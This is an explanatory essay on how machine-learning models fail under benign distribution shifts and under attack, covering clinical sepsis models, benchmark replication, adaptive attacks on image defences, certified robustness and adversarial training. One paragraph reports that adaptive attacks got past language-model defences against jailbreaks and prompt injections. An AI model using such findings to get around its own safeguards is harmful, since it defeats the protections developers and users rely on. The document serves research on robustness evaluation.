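Researchers often don't look for failures to generalise. The review *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* found 308 models in studies published up to September 2020, and researchers had tested only one-fifth of them on an independent sample. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) still described such tests as rare. Patel and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

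A hospital that uses a model sees only its own patients, so it can't easily tell whether the model works better elsewhere. Individual errors don't show this either. Even with the second Epic version, at least 74% of alerts were false at the scores in the table, so a nurse who sees many false alerts can't tell whether the model is failing or working as well as expected.

Some errors never enter the statistics. In the four-site study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If both the staff and the model missed a case of sepsis, the study would count the patient as not having it, and the model's failure to raise an alert would count as correct.

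An overall average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a model errs on 5% of most patients but on 30% of a group that makes up one patient in 20. Its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 6.25\%$$

which is only slightly above 5%, although patients in the small group are six times as likely to receive a wrong result.

Small samples make it hard to detect differences in a model's performance between groups. Coutts and colleagues found that their models' performance differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, but almost 96% of their first-episode patients were white, which left about 14 others. An accuracy of 65% measured on 14 people has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. Not every model has this weakness. When Wong and colleagues checked the second version of Epic's sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity,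 its performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no other major differences.

### Are attacks more dangerous?

One objection is that comparing how often models fail misses what makes attacks dangerous. An attacker can repeat a failure at will and aim it where it does the most damage. A pattern that blinds a self-driving car might never occur by chance, but an attacker could put it at a busy junction, where it might blind every passing car that runs the same software.

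For the car, this is a good reason to put attacks first. That is consistent with the argument from the four premises, because the fourth premise applies only where attackers are unlikely.

In other uses, the number of benign failures can be very large. If a model's error rate is two percentage points higher than its users believe, and they apply it to 100,000 patients a year, it will make 2,000 more errors a year than they expect. To do as much harm, an attacker would have to alter thousands of records or find far more damaging targets.

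Failures that nobody causes deliberately also repeat, because a model that misjudges one type of patient will do so wherever such patients appear. These failures can be concentrated where they do the most harm. The first Epic version did worst at the two hospitals in the network with the most sepsis. The second was weaker at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where sepsis was more common and patients tended to be more complex.

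The clinical studies did not count attacks, so they can't show which kind of failure does more harm in medicine. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 publications and found research on attacks only for deep-learning models. The two Epic versions use logistic regression and decision trees, so that research does not cover them. Evidence about attacks on such models may be lacking only because few people have looked for it.

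### Local repair and local validity

Another objection is that benign failures matter less because hospitals can often repair them with their own data, and patients, unlike attackers, don't react to the repair. Encouragingly, the second version of Epic's model outperformed the first at all four sites after local adjustment. But Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected earlier problems with its method. Because every site adjusted the model, Wong and colleagues can't say how well it would have worked without adjustment.

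Repairing a model also takes data. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends adjusting the second version on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The Michigan site had nearly that many in four months, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need seven years, and by then its oldest records might no longer represent its current patients. A hospital also has to discover that a model is failing before it can repair it, so being able to repair models is a reason to test whether they generalise.

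Some clinicians and statisticians question whether broad generalisability should be the goal. In *The Myth of Generalisability in Clinical Research and Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), Futoma and colleagues argue that overemphasising it can lead people to overlook systems that would be useful in patient care. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient. The order is a useful warning sign there, but not at a hospital that tests everyone. If a developer removes it from a model so that the model works at both hospitals, the model becomes worse for the first hospital's patients.

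A hospital that wants to use a model only on its own patients doesn't need it to work everywhere, because those patients are its target population. Much of the evidence supports this view. Patel and colleagues pooled results for five Epic tools and found that each tool's performance varied so much between sites that its average was a poor guide to its performance at any one site. They advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its output.

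Local validity still requires some generalising, since the hospital will use the model on future patients and on groups that were rare in its past data. Many hospitals are also too small to rely on local evidence alone. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and sepsis in 2.2% of them sees 44 cases a year. If the model catches 60% of those cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 45% to 75%, so it could be missing more than half of cases or catching three in four. Such a hospital has to combine its own results with evidence from other hospitals, so it needs to know which ones resemble it.

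A company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals, or a health service that approves a drug for a whole country, has a much broader target population, so good results at one hospital are not enough.

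## How is each tested, and what does a passed test show?

A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals can test generalisability by trying the model on new patients at new sites, and adversarial robustness by hiring specialists to break it. The new patients are a sample, so the company can use their results to estimate how often the model fails in the population they came from. The specialists search for inputs that make the model fail. If they find none, there may be none, or the search may not have been thorough enough.

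### A thousand cases without a failure

Suppose a model makes no serious error on 1,000 randomly chosen patients. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general the limit is roughly 3/n for n cases without a failure. To get it down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 of them.

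The limit applies only to cases drawn at random from the same population, and an attacker chooses cases deliberately. In the linear model with 1,000 small weights, changes chosen by coin toss had a probability of less than 1 in 10⁸⁰ of pushing a score 0.3 past the cut-off. A billion random tests would find no failures and would correctly estimate the failure rate under random noise, but an attacker who knows the weights would succeed at the first attempt.

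Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails, since even a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. They therefore recommend searching for the worst case even where nobody will attack. If a capable opponent can't make the system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by chance. This holds only for the kinds of change the opponent was allowed to make, which usually don't include a change in prevalence.

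Measuring adversarial robustness takes both sampling and search, because R_adv(f) is the average, over cases, of the greatest loss that any permitted change can cause. Testers can easily estimate the average from a few hundred or a few thousand cases. They usually cannot compute the greatest loss for each case exactly, so they use the most harmful change they can find. The worst permitted change is at least as harmful, so apart from sampling error, an attack test can underestimate R_adv(f) but not overestimate it.

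### Ten hospitals and the eleventh

A conclusion about hospitals in general requires a sample of hospitals, so data from a thousand patients at one hospital support only a conclusion about that hospital.

Suppose ten hospitals test how well a model ranks patients, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean is 0.75, and the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.06. The standard error of the mean is 0.06/√10 ≈ 0.019. With only ten hospitals the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives

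$$0.75 \pm 2.26 \times 0.019 \approx 0.75 \pm 0.04$$

A buyer at an eleventh hospital wants to know something else, namely how well the model will do there. That hospital will differ from the mean by as much as hospitals usually do, and the mean itself is slightly uncertain:

$$0.75 \pm 2.26 \times \sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.019^2} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.14$$

The model's performance at the new hospital may therefore be anywhere from about 0.61 (poor) to 0.89 (very good). Statisticians call this range a prediction interval. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* recommends using it to judge whether a model generalises, but with a slightly larger multiplier, which would widen the range to 0.60 to 0.90.

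Even with 100 hospitals, the range for a new hospital would still run from 0.63 to 0.87, because the hospitals really do differ. The mean, however, would be accurate to within 0.01.

The calculation assumes that each hospital measured its AUROC without error. If each score has a standard error of 0.03 because the hospital tested a limited number of patients, the uncertainty in the mean grows from 0.04 to 0.05. The range for the new hospital's true AUROC barely changes, but the range for its measured score in a study of the same size would be 0.59 to 0.91. Measurement error also inflates the observed spread between hospitals. If 0.06 were the spread of the measured scores, the true spread would be √(0.06² − 0.03²) ≈ 0.052.

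Published results show the same pattern. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) analysed QRISK2, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, at 364 general practices. The interval for its average AUROC was 0.826 to 0.833, while the range for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in hospital. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its average AUROC was 0.77, and the range for a new group was wider, at 0.63 to 0.87.

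The accuracy of predicted risks varies even more than the accuracy of rankings. For the COVID-19 model, the number of deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. Riley and colleagues describe a model for blood clots in the leg that looked almost perfect on average, predicting 1.02 cases for every actual one across 12 studies. In a new population, it might predict anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72 cases for every actual one.

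All these ranges assume the new site resembles the ones already tested. If the ten hospitals were teaching hospitals that volunteered, the range of 0.61 to 0.89 wouldn't apply to a small rural hospital. Similarly, results from the first utilities to try Opower's reports did not predict results at later ones well.

A model's AUROC can fall at a new site because the patients there are more alike, which makes them harder to rank, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model has stopped working. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so the greater similarity among the new patients accounted for about a third of the drop.

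Given so much variation, "validated" is a misleading label. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may take the label as approval for clinical use, although many models that have gone through some form of validation perform poorly. Van Calster and colleagues would not call a model externally valid even after good results at dozens of sites. But a hospital still has to decide whether to use the model, and dozens of good results that vary little are a strong reason to try it.

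### Do AI test scores carry over to new questions?

Developers usually test an AI model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or images with known answers. The score measures the model's performance on those items, but most readers take it as a measure of performance on a much larger population.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether results on ImageNet carry over to new photographs. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%.

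The difference between a model's error rates on the two test sets has three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{old} - \hat{R}_{new} = (\hat{R}_{old} - R_P) + (R_P - R_Q) + (R_Q - \hat{R}_{new})$$

The old photographs were drawn from the distribution P and the new ones from Q. The last part is chance, which amounts to about one point with 10,000 photographs. The part in the first brackets would be large if researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test photographs. Recent models should then have gained less on the new photographs than on the old, but each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, so most of the drop came from the middle part, a benign shift.

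They had tried to prevent this by recording the share of workers who agreed with each photograph's label and choosing new photographs whose shares matched those of the old. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose a pool holds 900 unclear photographs, which each worker accepts half the time, and 100 clear ones, which each worker accepts 90% of the time. If ten workers see each photograph, about 49 unclear ones and 93 clear ones will get at least eight votes. About a third of the photographs that seem clear are therefore unclear ones that got enough votes by chance. ImageNet's own photographs had already been selected for clarity, so fewer of them had a high share by chance.

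When Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 new workers each, the average share was 85% for the old set and 81% for the new. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, so the models had generalised better than they first appeared to. Still, it is striking that a small difference in how people selected photographs could lower accuracy so much.

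Researchers now test language models in the same way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

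Suppose a model always gets 150 of a benchmark's 200 questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain by about 6 points either way, because another 200 questions might include more or fewer that it can answer. Running the same test again wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. A different model might have a 75% chance of getting any question right. A single run is again uncertain by 6 points, but ten runs cut this to about 2. With n questions and k runs, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

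$$\frac{\sigma_{between}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{within}^2}{nk}$$

where σ²_between measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and σ²_within how much its answers to the same question vary between runs. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts.

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a lead on a leaderboard may not extend to new questions. The models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their answers to any one table question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between questions. To measure performance on tables more precisely, an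 evaluator should therefore prioritise new questions over repeated runs.

Even when a model's accuracy generalises, it still applies to questions like those in the benchmark, and users may ask very different ones. In *Deep Learning*, a talk on robustness, Carlini describes someone who sees a dog in the street and wants to know its breed. To get the accuracy measured on the benchmark, this person would have to ignore the dog, download a random dog picture from the test set and ask the model about that.

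An average also doesn't show how errors are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, and with four chances they could solve every family. When the test required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%.

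Independent errors alone would cause some of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. If the errors had all come from the same 3% of families, the consistent score would have stayed at 97%. The lower score shows that the errors are scattered over many families, so users can't easily tell which tasks to avoid.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. *Humanity's First Exam* is therefore partly a search for failures, and its error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The selection may also disadvantage those five models and closely related ones.

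Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports a related result for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers ran 14 models five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of the models' consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

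### What a threat model adds

A claim that a result generalises needs a target population, while a claim of adversarial robustness needs a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

*Goals* determine which errors count. A malware author wants a detector to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing from a false alarm about a harmless program. *Knowledge* ranges from the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs to full access to the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume, as cryptographers do, that attackers know how a defence works. A defence may rely on a secret, like a cryptographic key, if its owner can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from the model's outputs. *Capabilities* are the permitted changes, the set C in the definition of R_adv(f).

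A claim of adversarial robustness needs to state the attacker's limits. Without them, "this model resists attacks" is either impossible to test or trivially false, because an attacker could replace the whole input. Other researchers can try to refute, for example, the claim that a model keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker who knows its weights changes each pixel's value by up to 0.01. An attack that succeeds only by making larger changes doesn't refute that claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

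Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a model only against small input changes is still useful, because a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker. A model that passes may still fail against a realistic attacker, since real attackers often have other options.

### Defences that passed and later failed

Developers of a new defence often tested it with existing attacks. Those attacks had been adapted to earlier defences, so they could fail against a new one for reasons that had little to do with its security. For example, many attacks search for harmful inputs by following the gradient, and they got stuck when a defence made the gradient uninformative. The harmful inputs still existed, and attackers who took account of the defence could find them.

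Carlini and colleagues see very limited use in testing a defence with attacks that aren't adapted to it. The tester should ask why existing attacks fail and design new ones for that defence. This is hard for developers who have spent months building a defence and want it to work.

In a talk, Carlini describes how he and three other researchers ran adaptive attacks on 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2020. All 13 failed, and accuracy under attack fell to roughly zero. By then researchers routinely released their code and at least attempted adaptive attacks on their own defences, so the attempt alone is weak evidence of robustness. Existing attack methods, properly chosen and adjusted, were enough to break most of the 13.

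The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections are instructions planted in material the model reads.

A defence that survives an adaptive test has withstood attacks by particular people with a particular amount of time and computing power. The result is stronger evidence when the testers are skilled and independent. It doesn't justify a statistical bound such as "below 0.3% with 95% confidence", because the attacks the testers thought of aren't a random sample of all possible attacks.

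### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the same output for every input within a distance r of a given input. No attack within that distance can change the output, so there is no need to search for one.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. For each image, a program makes thousands of copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, has the model classify each copy and returns the answer with the most votes. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the votes and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified distance as

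$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, r is 0.64.

The formula works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds largely overlap, which limits how many votes can change. At a distance of 0.64, the winner's share could at worst fall from 90% to 50% and the runner-up's rise from 10% to 50%. At any shorter distance, the winner stays ahead.

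The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 0.64 to a single value. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image equally, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.0017 to each value.

The votes are a sample, so a certificate of this kind can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, says that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs, and argues that security-critical uses need certainty. Its own method builds the model so that a given change in the input can change the outputs only by a limited amount, which gives a guarantee without sampling. According to Cullen and colleagues, methods of this type can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but they suit fewer kinds of model and often certify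 smaller distances.

Attacks and certificates together can give upper and lower bounds on a model's true robustness. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack changes 350 of those correct answers, accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 55%. If certificates cover 300 of the correct answers, that accuracy is at least 30%. Because the images are a sample, each bound has about 3 percentage points of uncertainty when applied to the population they came from.

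A certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, and so would be certified on all of them. A certificate also doesn't show that the input is genuine. If someone has already altered a dying patient's record so that the model classifies the patient as low-risk, that answer can still be certified. And certificates for small changes to pixel values are unlikely to cover a rotated image.

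Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" leads owners to neglect other protections. They also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, because the certified distances can help an attacker. Their criticism is about how people interpret certificates and doesn't invalidate the proofs. For an owner who knows that the original input is sound and that attackers can make only the certified kind of change, a certificate is much stronger evidence than a failed attack.

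*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes saving computation by using full certificates less often. This gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over inputs instead of for each one. The average is taken over a particular population of inputs, so the user again has to ask whether future inputs will resemble that population.

### How test results expire

Test results on populations become outdated because patients, treatments and measurements change. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it initially predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline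 over the same years, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

Benchmark scores can also become less valid over time if questions leak into the data used to train new models, because a model may then score well on questions it has already seen. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions to keep their test useful. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't access.

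A better attack can invalidate a passed adversarial test even when the model and its users haven't changed. The 13 defences were as weak when they were published as when they failed, so their developers' figures for accuracy under attack were wrong from the start. EuroSCORE's AUROC and death rates for 2001, by contrast, were correct for that year. A successful attack remains valid evidence against the version of the model it broke.

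A certificate for a given model and input stays valid against any attack within its limits, including attacks invented later, but no longer applies once the developer changes the model. A hospital that refits its model every year to keep up with changes in its patients therefore needs new attack tests and new certificates for each version.

The hospital can use data from past years to estimate how fast accuracy drifts and decide how often to check it. It has no comparable record for predicting when someone will find a better attack, so it has to follow the research and repeat the adversarial tests when a relevant attack appears.

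## Does protection against attacks also protect against benign shifts?

Protection against attacks helps with some benign shifts, but with few of those that matter most in practice. Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, also helps them handle random noise, blur and slight movements between video frames. It has barely improved accuracy on photographs from new sources, and it can make a model rely more on spurious features.

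### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program shows the model a batch of labelled images, computes the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Adversarial training runs an attack before each adjustment:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, use the gradient to find the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move the pixels a short way in that direction. If the total change exceeds the limit ε, shrink it until it fits.
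4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

The program then repeats the search on a new batch. It has to do this every time because the weights have changed, so the model always trains against attacks on its current version. The goal is a low R_adv(f), the average loss after the worst permitted change, although a few search steps find that change only approximately.

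The extra searches in adversarial training often add 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an ImageNet accuracy of 75.8% after ordinary training, 63.9% after training against changes of up to 4/255 of a pixel's range, and 54.5% when the limit is 8/255.

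There was still good reason to expect benefits beyond security. People hardly notice a change of 4/255 per pixel, so a network whose prediction changes in response must be using patterns that people don't use. Some of those patterns may be accidents of the training data. If training stops the network from using them, the network may rely instead on shapes and parts that indicate the same object in other photographs.

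This argument doesn't hold for spurious features that are large. The sea behind a gull may fill most of a photograph, and no change of 4/255 per pixel will turn it into a field. A network can therefore learn to ignore every tiny change and still rely on the sea to recognise gulls.

### Random noise and the nearest error

The expectation holds up best for random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier and one image at distance d from the boundary between two answers. Noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when that movement exceeds d. If this happens in a share μ of noisy copies, then

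$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the formula for certificates. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

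By the same formula, doubling a linear classifier's distance to the nearest error requires cutting its error rate under the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million. Making a linear classifier much harder to attack therefore also makes it much better at handling noise.

Neural networks aren't linear, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks, they found them at about the distances the formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the classifier's error rate μ under this kind of noise is below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier that often fails on noisy images therefore can't be secure against attacks on them.

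Ford and colleagues then tested networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both improved average accuracy. Adversarial training helped more with blur, while training on noise helped more with noise. But both made the networks much worse at fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

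Ford and colleagues do not explain these failures. One plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training makes the network insensitive to small differences.

Their work also provides an easy check on new defences, which is to measure accuracy under random noise. Several published defences that only made the gradient uninformative failed to improve this accuracy, so their developers would have seen from this check that something was wrong.

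Ford and colleagues conclude that research on attacks and research on corrupted images address essentially the same problem. Their conclusion is convincing for noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, but the results for fog and contrast show that it doesn't extend to every corruption.

### 204 models on real photographs

Fog added by a program is still an artificial change to a photograph. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that withstand such synthetic changes also cope with unmodified photographs from new sources. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. These included 78 ordinary models and 86 that developers had tried to make more robust through adversarial training, altered training images or changes to the network design.

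A fair comparison has to allow for differences in ordinary accuracy. Among the ordinary models, higher accuracy on the standard test went with higher accuracy on new photographs, along an almost perfectly regular curve. A new method might therefore score better on new photographs only because it produces a better model in general. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as the accuracy a model has beyond what this curve predicts:

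$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard test. They also define *relative robustness*, which compares a modified model f′ with the model f that it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on the standard test and 64% on new photographs. After adversarial training, it scores 62% and 55%. If ordinary models that score 62% on the standard test usually score 49% on the new photographs, the adversarially trained model's effective robustness is 55 − 49 = +6 points. Its relative robustness is 55 − 64 = −9 points. It loses less accuracy on the new photographs than expected, but the original model is still the better choice for them because it is more accurate. A training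 method is useful only if both measures are positive.

Few of the 86 models achieved this. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test described in the previous section, had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness under attack and 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, so a model's resistance to attacks was practically useless for predicting how well it would handle new photographs.

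The main exception was video. For this test, researchers had collected frames that look nearly alike to a person, and a model counted as right only if it was right on the worst frame in a short stretch. On average, adversarially trained models scored as follows on two video collections, in percentage points (relative robustness is for ResNet-50 models):

| Video collection | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
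|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 | −0.7 |

Effective robustness rose because the test closely resembles an attack that makes small changes. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, and the test counts the worst of them. But relative robustness was negative, so ordinary models still gave more correct answers on their worst frames.

Taori and colleagues found little transfer overall, but adversarial training was more clearly useful on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One adversarially trained model, which also had a modified design, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Ignoring fine detail may help here, because a painted dog keeps a dog's outline but not the texture of its fur.

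More varied training data helped with more kinds of shift than any other method, though the gains were small. On ImageNetV2 and the three similar tests, the clearest gains in effective robustness among accurate models came from networks trained on much larger collections, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 points in the examples Taori and colleagues give. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. A large collection did not always produce a gain, since another network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

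Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet to test whether quantity alone matters. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness didn't change, nor did it change when they reduced the number of classes. More images from the same source may therefore be less useful than images from different sources, although the experiment covered only collections smaller than ImageNet. By the same reasoning, a hospital might gain more from collecting other hospitals' records than from collecting more of its own.

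### How attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues use a linear model to explain how adversarial training can do harm. The model predicts an outcome y from core features, which determine the outcome, and spurious features, which correlate with the core ones in the training data but add no information once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training puts all the weight on the core features.

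Let θ be the list of weights and e = y − θ·x the model's error on a case. An attacker who adds a change δ to the features moves the prediction by θ·δ. The largest possible movement is ε‖θ‖, where ε is the attacker's limit and ‖θ‖ is a measure of the weights' size. The attacker chooses the direction that adds to the existing error, so the average squared error under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,\mathbb{E}|e| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

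The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two are a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The right measure of size depends on what limits the attacker:

- If the limit is on the sum of all changes (called ℓ1), the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, so ‖θ‖ is the largest weight.
- If the limit is on the square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ2), ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights.
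- If the limit is on each change separately (ℓ∞), as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

Suppose the outcome equals a single core feature, and a spurious feature equals the core one plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. One model gives the core feature a weight of 1. Another gives each feature a weight of 0.5, so its predictions are off by half the random error. With ε = 0.5 and bell-shaped errors, the average squared errors are:

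| Attacker's limit | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Ordinary training favours the first model. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, the second model is better because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between two features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so using the second feature brings no advantage.

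That last result depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The weights then add up to 0.67 instead of 1, and the loss under ℓ∞ attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.17, which is better than using the core feature alone.

Suppose both models are used in a population where the spurious feature has the same spread as before but is unrelated to the core feature. If the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, the second model's squared error without any attack rises from 0.01 to 0.51, while the first model's stays at 0. Protection against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks has therefore made the second model worse at handling a benign shift.

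Moayeri and colleagues point out two limits of their analysis. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, but a feature such as an object's colour may be spurious and still be inseparable from the object. It also describes the objective of adversarial training rather than the result of training on finite data.

They therefore tested twenty ImageNet networks of two sizes, each adversarially trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five strengths. One test used ImageNet-C, in which noise, blur and similar corruptions affect both object and background. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same share of ordinary accuracy for all networks, whether or not they were adversarially trained.

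Another test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, often at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ordinary accuracy than normally trained networks did. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations that no longer hold in ObjectNet, but an unusual angle also changes how the object looks, so the test can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

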